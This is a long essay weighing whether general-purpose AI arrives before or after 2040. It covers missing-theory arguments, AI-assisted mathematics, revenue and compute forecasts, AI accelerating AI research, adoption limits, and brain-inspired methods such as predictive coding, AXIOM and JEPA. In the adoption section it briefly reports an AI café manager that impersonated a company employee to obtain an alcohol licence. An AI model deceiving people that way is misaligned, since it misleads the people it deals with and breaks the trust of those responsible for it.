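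LeCun's stronger argument, which he made to an audience in Seoul on October 12, is that a system cannot act safely or reliably unless it can predict the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). To do this, it needs a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that follows. As evidence that present systems lack one, he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

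This would require a new theory only if present methods failed even when developers trained them on video and robot data, and LeCun's examples do not establish that. By those examples, a robot would clearly refute him if it ran on a large network trained in the usual way and did a 10-year-old's chores in a house it had never seen. LeCun's failed prediction about the object on the table is a reason for some caution, but that was a question in words, and the robot is a much better test of what he means.

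LeCun's view also fits the evidence of 2026 better than it might seem. On the same day in Seoul, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he said that current AI reproduces the knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software development. In Nam's report, he explains this large exception by saying that code and mathematics are predictable sequences and the real world is not. "Checkable" would describe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis better than "predictable", and it would put LeCun's view close to Gary Marcus's.

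### Skill and general intelligence

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, argues that with enough examples, developers can make a program good at almost any task they know about in advance. In his view, intelligence lies in handling problems that nobody prepared the program for, and high scores on familiar problems reveal little about that ability. Chollet has said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", which *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

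The argument for a new theory also requires the claim that large networks cannot learn to handle unfamiliar problems efficiently. Results from 2026 have weakened this claim more than the argument's others. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability, and Astra did well on it with existing methods. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run on the standard software cost $26,000 and that the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep.

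Chollet's distinction still holds even if the added claim is wrong. The games are small and have a goal that the player can find, whereas an employee often has to decide what the goal should be. The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-4, will cover open-ended innovation. If present methods master it as quickly as they mastered ARC-AGI-3, this argument for a new theory will have little support left.

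Some researchers who hold this view want to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the previous puzzle test. It searches for the short program that best explains each puzzle. It solved 13% of the public puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it scored 32% on the contest leaderboard. These results support mixing the two approaches, although 13% is far from general intelligence. Case and Danger do not want a return to purely symbolic AI.

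Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks their recent successes come from combining them with symbolic systems. He argues that they have improved most in mathematics because Lean, a symbolic system, can check their work there. In his view, they remain unreliable elsewhere, and more of the same training will not fix this. Broad success without such a checker would refute his view, and he accepted a version of that test in the ten-task standard he set with Miles Brundage.

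Marcus and Sutton both want to replace today's language models, but with nearly opposite things. Marcus values Lean's mathematical library, more than two million lines that hundreds or even thousands of people wrote over years. Sutton wants agents to learn from their own experience "rather than from us". At least one of them is wrong about the missing theory, and the AI companies could show that both are.

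### Whether the 2026 proofs contain new ideas

The autumn's proofs are the obvious evidence against the claim that AI has no ideas of its own. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), written within two days of the announcement, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives reasons for not reading too much into it. Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, guided the work for months. The proof depended on Lean and its library, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. It runs to 250,000 pages and, so far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new techniques or concepts. He compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

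Human guidance matters in many of these results, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But guidance does not explain all of the results. OpenAI's October release reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had mostly received a single prompt for each one. Marcus was more open-minded about that release, writing in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to know. He particularly wanted to know the failure rate. By Mowshowitz's account, the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

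The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that all 372 papers contain "clever new ideas", and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. Other writers argue that a proof nobody understands misses the point. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, follows the mathematician Bill Thurston in holding that mathematics produces understanding, with theorems as a by-product. Most of the achievement in Bessis's own second-best theorem lay in getting the preliminaries right, after which the proof was easy. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, even define a proof as something that gives people insight, and say that the AI proofs don't.

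That definition settles a question about mathematics but helps little in forecasting AI, because a machine could have an excellent idea that no human has yet understood. Marcus's remark about the lack of new concepts is similarly weak, because two days is not long enough to search 17 million lines of Lean for concepts. Mathematicians now have an easier version to work from, which is 76,000 lines long and appeared on November 25. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed it.

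Benson-Tilsen has a more useful standard, which is whether AI models come up with interesting mathematical concepts. When asked whether AI solutions to some smaller open problems had changed his mind, he said they had changed it very little, or that their effect was hard to evaluate. He considers proving something new a broader and easier category than thinking up a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many such concepts directly from models' reasoning and building theories on them, though he might still not find it decisive.

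By that standard the question is open, and the next few years of mathematics should answer it. The proofs refute the cruder claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. They barely weaken Byrnes's argument, since a model can find a proof and retain nothing afterwards, and they don't address LeCun's point about robots.

### From a missing theory to a date

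People can believe that a theory is missing without expecting general-purpose AI to arrive after 2040. If aiscroll's *The Man Who Raised $1 Billion* (2026) is accurate, LeCun expects the shift away from language models to take three to five years, which would put it around 2029 to 2031. Patel, who thinks present models lack key abilities, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that he expects actual AGI "in the next decade or two", or roughly 2035 to 2045.

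Benson-Tilsen comes closest to the second-wave view, and even he argues only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. He wants more people to work on projects that would be useful if AGI takes 20 or 50 years. Demski's experience suggests how uncertain these estimates are. His median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talks to people who expect it soon.

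The chance of AGI before 2040 depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. Suppose turning a finished theory into AGI takes five years, so the theory must be complete by the end of 2034, eight years from now. If one idea is missing and researchers have a one in fifteen chance of finding it each year, they will take 15 years on average, but they have a 42% chance of finding it in time. Now suppose three ideas are missing and researchers must find them in order, with a one in five chance each year of finding the next one. The average wait is still 15 years, but the chance of finding all three in time is only 20%.

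Someone who thinks that a single learning algorithm is missing should therefore still give general-purpose AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2040. A later date fits better with Benson-Tilsen's view that many ideas have to come in order. A single idea could also take until after 2040 to find, but a forecaster who expects this needs a reason to think the idea is that hard to find.

Models might also find the missing ideas themselves. In Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the Riemann proof, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He adds that only a week earlier, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2035. Demski's reply about models taking over the research also depends on their being able to find the missing ideas. So far, the evidence from ordinary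 research is against this, since models showed little originality in Epoch AI's research tasks.

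## The view that it takes decades even if no theory is missing

Present methods might be able to do most desk work without any new theory, but not until after 2040, because they need more hardware, data and practice in real workplaces than they will get before then.

Ege Erdil made the best-known version of this case in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), while working at Epoch AI. His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, or roughly 2045, a milestone close to the desk-work threshold. He gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

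### Revenue, hardware and Moravec's paradox

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil uses revenue instead. Jobs that people could do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the US. Scaling this up to the world, and allowing for other countries having fewer such jobs, he gets $20 trillion a year. AI that earned that much would be doing roughly all remote work. If the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion a quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries.

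Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the whole process would take seven years at constant growth but 26 with Erdil's slowdown. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

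Erdil also considers the computing power needed to run AI, rather than train it. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Brains evolved over a very long time to see, move and cope with their surroundings, but had almost no time to evolve for arithmetic. Computers therefore overtake people first, and by the widest margins, at tasks brains do badly. By his figures, they are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research an AI agent does. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves on to work that brains do well. If it does, automating all remote work would take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it.

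If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, equivalent to four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, AI would comfortably pass humanity's total by 2045.

Growth since then has been faster than Erdil expected. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast from July, Wiblin says the world's AI computing power is tripling every year. At that rate it would match all human brains in early 2032, although chip production probably can't sustain that rate past 2030. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been doubling about every four months and was on track to pass $200 billion a year by the end of 2026.

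That is 1% of Erdil's threshold, or just under seven doublings short of it. If the next doubling takes four months and growth then slows as he expects, AI companies reach the threshold around 2035. If the next doubling takes a year, they reach it around 2050. His method can give a date before or after 2040, depending on whether the past year's growth was a new trend or a temporary spurt. The comparison is rough because it uses AI companies' sales rather than Nvidia's.

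The evidence on costs also weighs against Erdil's expectation that agents would become slower and more expensive as their work got harder. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of a person's as the tasks got longer. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half in the months after coding agents became popular, which suggests that each chip is doing more valuable work. But METR's tasks are mostly software, where Moravec's paradox works in AI's favour.

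Erdil does not seem to have published a new median since. He left Epoch for Mechanize, a start-up that says on its website, according to Fortune, that the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks Erdil and other forecasters, found that everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier, but it isn't clear that Erdil revised his.

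### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Many forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that AI will take over AI research first. Better AI would find better algorithms, which would make better AI, and this loop could continue in existing data centres. The extreme version is called a software-only singularity. Progress speeds up if AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find, and otherwise it slows down.

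Erdil thinks an explosion driven by software alone will probably stall. A researcher's job is messier than writing code, so he doubts that AI will master it long before other remote work. Research also requires experiments, which use scarce chips. Many of the improvements that matter work only at large scale, so a lab can't test them on small models. A million automated researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Erdil admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He gives a chance of about 10% that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He still expects explosive growth eventually, once AI has automated enough of the economy to expand the production of chips and everything else.

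An anecdote from Wiblin supports him. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Those tasks became several hundred times faster, and the field seems to have needed that speedup just to keep progress steady.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks a shortage of chips slows the loop much less than Erdil thinks it does. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how fast researchers work and C is their computing power for experiments. He credits algorithms with two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest. If researchers worked four times as fast with the same chips, algorithms would improve about 2.1 times as fast, and AI as a whole about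 1.8 times as fast.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent on labour and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula across that range to show how fast AI would progress compared with today, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Researchers' speed, with the same chips | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
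| 10 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 30 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times | 7.5 times |

With the lowest exponent, even researchers who work 30 times faster barely double the pace of progress, and Erdil is mostly right. With the highest, they could make a few years of progress in one year. If chips were a hard limit, faster researchers would speed up algorithmic progress by almost nothing, and no exponent in this range would apply.

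A hard limit seems unlikely, though. If everyone in AI research had always worked at a fiftieth of their actual speed, progress would surely have been slower, so speed must matter over some range. It would be an odd coincidence if today's mix of people and chips were exactly at the point where more speed stops helping. Erdil's side could answer that companies would have hired more people, but that would have cost a great deal.

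### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses the eightfold figure to test whether the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code were useful only in fixed proportion to their other work, then code output could at most double, however fast AI wrote it. An eightfold rise rules out such a strict bottleneck if the extra code is useful. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents let each researcher get about 2.5 times as much done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he concedes that AI may write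 longer code for the same purpose, or code that hardly matters.

AI's judgement still lags behind. Anthropic found that when its researchers had chosen a poor next step, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, Wiblin notes, AI did better only 20% of the time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

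The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent months investigating Anthropic with unusual access to internal data. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. It adds that METR thought AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the change and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In July, Wiblin had attributed an earlier jump to the size of one new model, after which progress seemed to return to its old rate. METR's finding makes that explanation look incomplete. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's judgment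 about what caused the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to explain the doubled pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which have not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' speed must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas run out sooner when people work faster, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at maybe ten times. In April, Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of only 1.55 times. He wrote then that if he came to believe it was fourfold, his median for AI matching people at AI research would move from five years away to two and a half.

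Erdil did not expect a substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, so METR's finding counts against his view. It does not contradict his 10% forecast, which concerns a tenfold speed-up on a nearly fixed stock of chips. METR measured a doubling, in a year when the world's AI computing power was growing about threefold. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, could fully automate AI research.

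### Invention, application and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and adoption is slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged the whole factory floor around them. Even a laboratory that automated its own research would still have to sell the results to hospitals, insurers and government offices.

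One of their examples is software from Epic, a health records company, that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals that discover such errors in use have good reason to adopt the next product slowly, however capable it is.

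Figures for 2026 mostly fit this account. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees said in the third quarter that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Meanwhile, AI's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about a year.

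One worker in six uses AI daily four years after ChatGPT's release, which is still quick compared with the spread of electricity. Adoption can also be very fast where the users are experts and mistakes do little harm. For example, Claude wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80% of it fifteen months later. The labour market may already be responding. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that the gap in employment between jobs more and less exposed to AI was still widening in the middle of the year. Interest rates and remote work do not seem to explain the gap, but the lab says it can't yet tell whether AI is the cause.

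The comparison with factories would not hold if AI could do a whole job. An employer can hire a remote worker without rearranging anything, and might hire such an AI just as easily. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders prefer the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI did less well at running a business in a case Wiblin describes, in which the company Andon Labs had an AI manage a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied for permission to put tables outside. It also missed deadlines for ordering food, bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés with human managers also fail, but few employers would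 tolerate the impersonation.

The economy as a whole could change even more slowly. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* describes an argument by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang based on Baumol's law, the principle that the slowest essential sectors hold back overall productivity. Electricity and the internet made some sectors about a thousand times more productive, yet each added less than one percentage point to growth in income per person in the leading economies. Similarly, AI could do nearly all desk work while houses, meals and nursing care require as much labour as before, until robots can do that work too.

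Slow adoption therefore delays job losses more than it delays AGI, which depends only on what AI can do. Only Erdil's argument gives a reason to expect AGI itself after 2040, and it depends on a slowdown in growth that had not begun by the middle of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more relevant to general work bots. If capable machines existed by 2040, some would probably be in regular paid use by 2059 even if adoption started slowly. If they appeared only in the mid-2050s, a few years of safety testing and cautious buying could make the forecast fail.

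## What brain-inspired theories propose and what they have shown

If present methods fall short, the second-wave forecast depends on someone finding a theory of how brains learn or act that engineers can use to build a machine. Several candidates exist, and researchers have turned most of them into working programs. The programs' results give some idea of how close researchers are to such a theory.

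### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It proposes that each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and that the levels then adjust their activity and connections to reduce the prediction errors. AI researchers usually reverse the direction of these predictions. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) explains that in most trained predictive coding networks, the predictions run from input to output, as in an ordinary neural network.

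Call the activity of layer k hₖ, and the activity that the layer before predicts for it fₖ(hₖ₋₁). The network's "energy" is half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

E = ½ Σ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

To learn from a labelled picture, the program fixes the first layer to the picture and the last layer to the correct label. The layers in between change their activity until the energy stops falling. The program adjusts the weights only after this, changing each one slightly to reduce the remaining error.

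Backpropagation has no such settling phase. It sends an error signal back through the network in strict order, and the change to any weight depends on all the weights between it and the output. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) give this as the reason many researchers think the brain cannot use backpropagation, since a connection between two neurons has no access to the strength of distant ones. In predictive coding, the change to a weight depends only on the activity and error of the layers it joins.

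A network with one middle unit is enough to show the difference. Suppose the input and the correct output are both 1, the first weight, w₁, is 0.5, and the second, w₂, is 1. When the network runs forwards, the middle unit's activity, h, and the output are both 0.5, so the output is 0.5 too low.

Predictive coding now holds the output at 1 and lets h move. The energy is ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(1 − h)², which starts at 0.125. Raising h reduces the error at the output but creates one at the middle unit, which no longer matches the value predicted for it. The two errors balance at h = 0.75, where each is 0.25 and the energy has halved. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at the unit it feeds into times the activity of the unit it comes from. This product is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for w₁ and 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weights become 0.55 and 1.0375, and the output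 rises to about 0.57.

Backpropagation leaves h at 0.5. It changes w₂ in proportion to the output error times h, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and w₁ in proportion to the output error times w₂ times the input, which is 0.5. At the same learning rate, the output rises to 0.63. Both methods move both weights in the right direction, but in different proportions.

A variation called nudging brings them closer. The program leaves the output free and adds only a weak pull towards the right answer, then divides the resulting changes by the strength of the pull. Better still, it also lets the network settle under an equally weak push away from the answer, and compares the two states. With a pull of 0.05, the small network gives these results, before multiplying by the learning rate:

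| Method | Change to w₁ | Change to w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Predictive coding, output held at the answer | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Predictive coding, weak pull only | 0.455 | 0.238 |
| Predictive coding, weak pull and push compared | 0.505 | 0.250 |

### Deeper networks and ImageNet

Depth was the main obstacle for predictive coding networks for years. Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, report that performance drops once a network has more than five to seven layers. Nearly all the error stays near the output, so the early layers have little to learn from. They boosted the error as it reached each layer using precision weighting, an idea from neuroscience that the brain turns some error signals up and others down. Together with a new rule for updating the weights, this let 15-layer networks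 compete with networks trained by backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures. They concede that the new rule makes the method less plausible as a description of the brain.

Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of up to 128 layers by rescaling the signals between layers, though only on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Seely and Gould, of Sakana AI, had each layer keep a running total of its past errors. Their networks matched networks of the same depth trained with backpropagation, including deep, narrow ones, where ordinary predictive coding does badly.

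In October 2025 the thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* still described training networks of ten or more layers on large datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge. Eight months later Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared a weak pull with a weak push, as in the last row of the table. The network's first guess was wrong on 33.8% of the test pictures, against 32.4% for the same network trained by backpropagation. All of its top five guesses were wrong on 13.2%, against 12.2% with backpropagation.

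That error rate is lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, so by this measure predictive coding is about 14 years behind. Training was also slow, taking 18 days on one chip compared with 36 hours for backpropagation, although Kerjan and colleagues think better software would help. A version that needs only one settled state, and is easier to imagine in a brain, trained in ten days and made slightly more errors.

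These advances are real, but they support the second-wave view less than they seem to. Several of them bring predictive coding's weight changes closer to backpropagation's, and a method that reproduces those changes with twelve times the computation can only produce the kind of network that already exists. If predictive coding has an advantage of its own, it may come from letting activity settle before the weights change. Earlier experiments suggest that this gives the updates useful extra information, but Seely and Gould's method loses this property when it converges fully.

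The other hope is special hardware. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues for chips whose connections all work at once, which would avoid the long time an ordinary chip spends simulating the settling. Kerjan and colleagues are unsure whether predictive coding networks would run efficiently on such hardware. Even if they did, training would only become cheaper, which would help present methods as much as any successor.

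### Active inference and AXIOM

Active inference, developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends the same idea from perception to action. An agent keeps a model of the world and chooses actions that should bring about what it prefers and also reduce its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning can do both too, but *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers often add the search for information as a separate component. In active inference, both belong to one quantity. For each possible sequence of actions, the agent adds up

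expected log-probability of reward + expected information gain

over the steps ahead, and picks the sequence with the highest total. Information gain measures how much the agent expects its own model to change.

The best-known test is AXIOM, a game-playing program from the company VERSES that uses neither a neural network nor backpropagation. It splits each frame of a game into objects with a position, colour and shape (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, *AXIOM*, 2025). It models their movement with a small library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, and learns what makes an object switch from one to another. When nothing in the library fits, it adds an entry. Every 500 frames it looks for entries it can merge, which lets it learn a general rule from a few cases, for example that it loses points when the ball hits the bottom of the screen.

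AXIOM was compared with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement learning programs that learn from relatively little experience. Each program played ten simple games for 10,000 steps per game. The table gives average total scores over ten runs, where higher is better. The last column shows AXIOM without the information-gain term.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
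| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of them in two. It did worse than both in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text claims that it at least matched them in every game. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. The two rivals did improve with more practice in the games where they had seemed to play at random.

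The last column makes it hard to credit active inference for the result. Without the information-gain term, the part most distinctive of the theory, the average score was higher in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Removing the merging step cut the scores in Gold and Hunt by about three-quarters. AXIOM's speed seems to come mostly from merging and from the built-in assumption that the world consists of objects moving in simple ways. VERSES also designed the games, whose single-coloured shapes suit this assumption. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they built in such assumptions by hand, and say that a program able to discover them itself could take on more complex games such as Minecraft.

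Present methods have since become better at learning new games too, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. AXIOM, unlike Astra, starts with no experience, so the comparison isn't quite fair to it. But Astra's results weaken the claim that only a very different design can learn a game quickly.

In June VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations and looking for strategic alternatives, so it may not develop AXIOM further. Its research lab had also employed co-authors of two of the predictive coding papers above. The approach has lost a backer, but one company's retreat is weak evidence about a theory.

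### The Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the research company Numenta, bases his theory on the similarity of the cortex throughout, since it consists largely of narrow columns of neurons with much the same internal structure. He argues that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking where its own patch of skin or retina is on the object as that patch moves. On the traditional view, columns that receive signals from the eyes or skin detect simple features such as edges, and the brain recognises a whole object only after combining features over many levels.

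Suppose someone reaches into a dark cupboard and touches a curved rim with one finger. The signals that a column receives from the fingertip could fit several objects, such as a mug, a bowl or a glass. The finger then moves down and touches a handle, and because the column tracks how far the finger has moved, only the mug still fits. If the person grasps the object with the whole hand, many columns can compare their candidates and identify the mug at once. The theory gets its name from these many separate models of the same object.

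In *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), Clay and colleagues implement the column as a software unit called a learning module. Each module has its own sensor and models. All modules exchange information in a common format, so a module connected to a camera could work with one connected to a touch sensor. They describe their first system, Monty, as a simple first-generation version.

So far the researchers have evaluated Monty only on perceiving three-dimensional objects. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) compares it with a vision transformer, a standard neural network for images. Monty needs far less computation to learn, because it does not have to calculate how every weight in a large network affects the error. It also compares well on the computation needed to recognise objects. To keep that comparison fair, the researchers let Monty see only one side of each object. When it could move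 around the object, it needed much less computation to do equally well.

The result is relevant to sample efficiency and continual learning, where critics think present methods are weakest. A system that adds a new object without recalculating everything it knows might avoid losing old skills. But present methods already recognise objects well, and a general work bot also has to plan, talk and decide what matters. Clay and colleagues expect the same modules to represent things at any level of abstraction, from a mug to an insurance policy. Most of the theory's promise for AI depends on that claim, which Monty's tests do not cover.

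### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A program that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a summary of the frame, and learns what the summary should contain.

During training, the program hides part of a video. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x into a list of numbers, called a representation. A second encoder, Ē, does the same for the hidden part y. A third network, the predictor P, tries to work out the second representation from the first, given the location m of the hidden part. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the total absolute difference between the two:

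L = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

The prediction error would be zero if the encoders turned every video into the same numbers, but the representation would be useless. To discourage this, the program sets Ē's weights to a slowly moving average of E's instead of training Ē directly.

LeCun's former team at Meta used this method in V-JEPA 2. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It identified the action in 77.3% of clips in a test of motion understanding, and in kitchen videos its five best guesses included the next action about 40% of the time. The team then trained it on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, and it learned to predict how an arm's movements would change the scene.

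To use the model, an engineer supplies a picture of the goal. The program imagines the result of many possible movements, and chooses the ones whose predicted representation comes closest to that of the goal. The arm moves a little, and the program plans again. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on arms in two laboratories, without any training for those tasks. The average success rates were:

| Task | Cup | Box |
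|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% |
| Pick up the object and place it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The arms also reached a given point every time. These are good results for so little robot data, and they support LeCun's argument that an agent can plan with a learned world model. But the tasks are very simple, and for the pick-and-place task, people did part of the planning by supplying three goal pictures in sequence, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The success rates in each laboratory are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten attempts per task, so small differences mean little.

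JEPA is also the least brain-like of these approaches. LeCun takes inspiration from how children learn by watching, but V-JEPA 2 is a large transformer trained by backpropagation on videos that people made. Nearly all of its methods are present ones, and the new part is what the network has to predict. If JEPA led to general work bots, people would argue about whether present methods had fallen short, and little of the credit would belong to neuroscience.

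### Learning and steering

No one has built a working system based on Steven Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. The steering part lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely fix how it works. It supplies hunger, pain, curiosity and social instincts. When a toddler first tastes a biscuit, the steering part reacts to the sugar. The learning part then comes to value plans that lead to the biscuit tin, including ones that no gene could have specified, such as dragging a chair across the kitchen.

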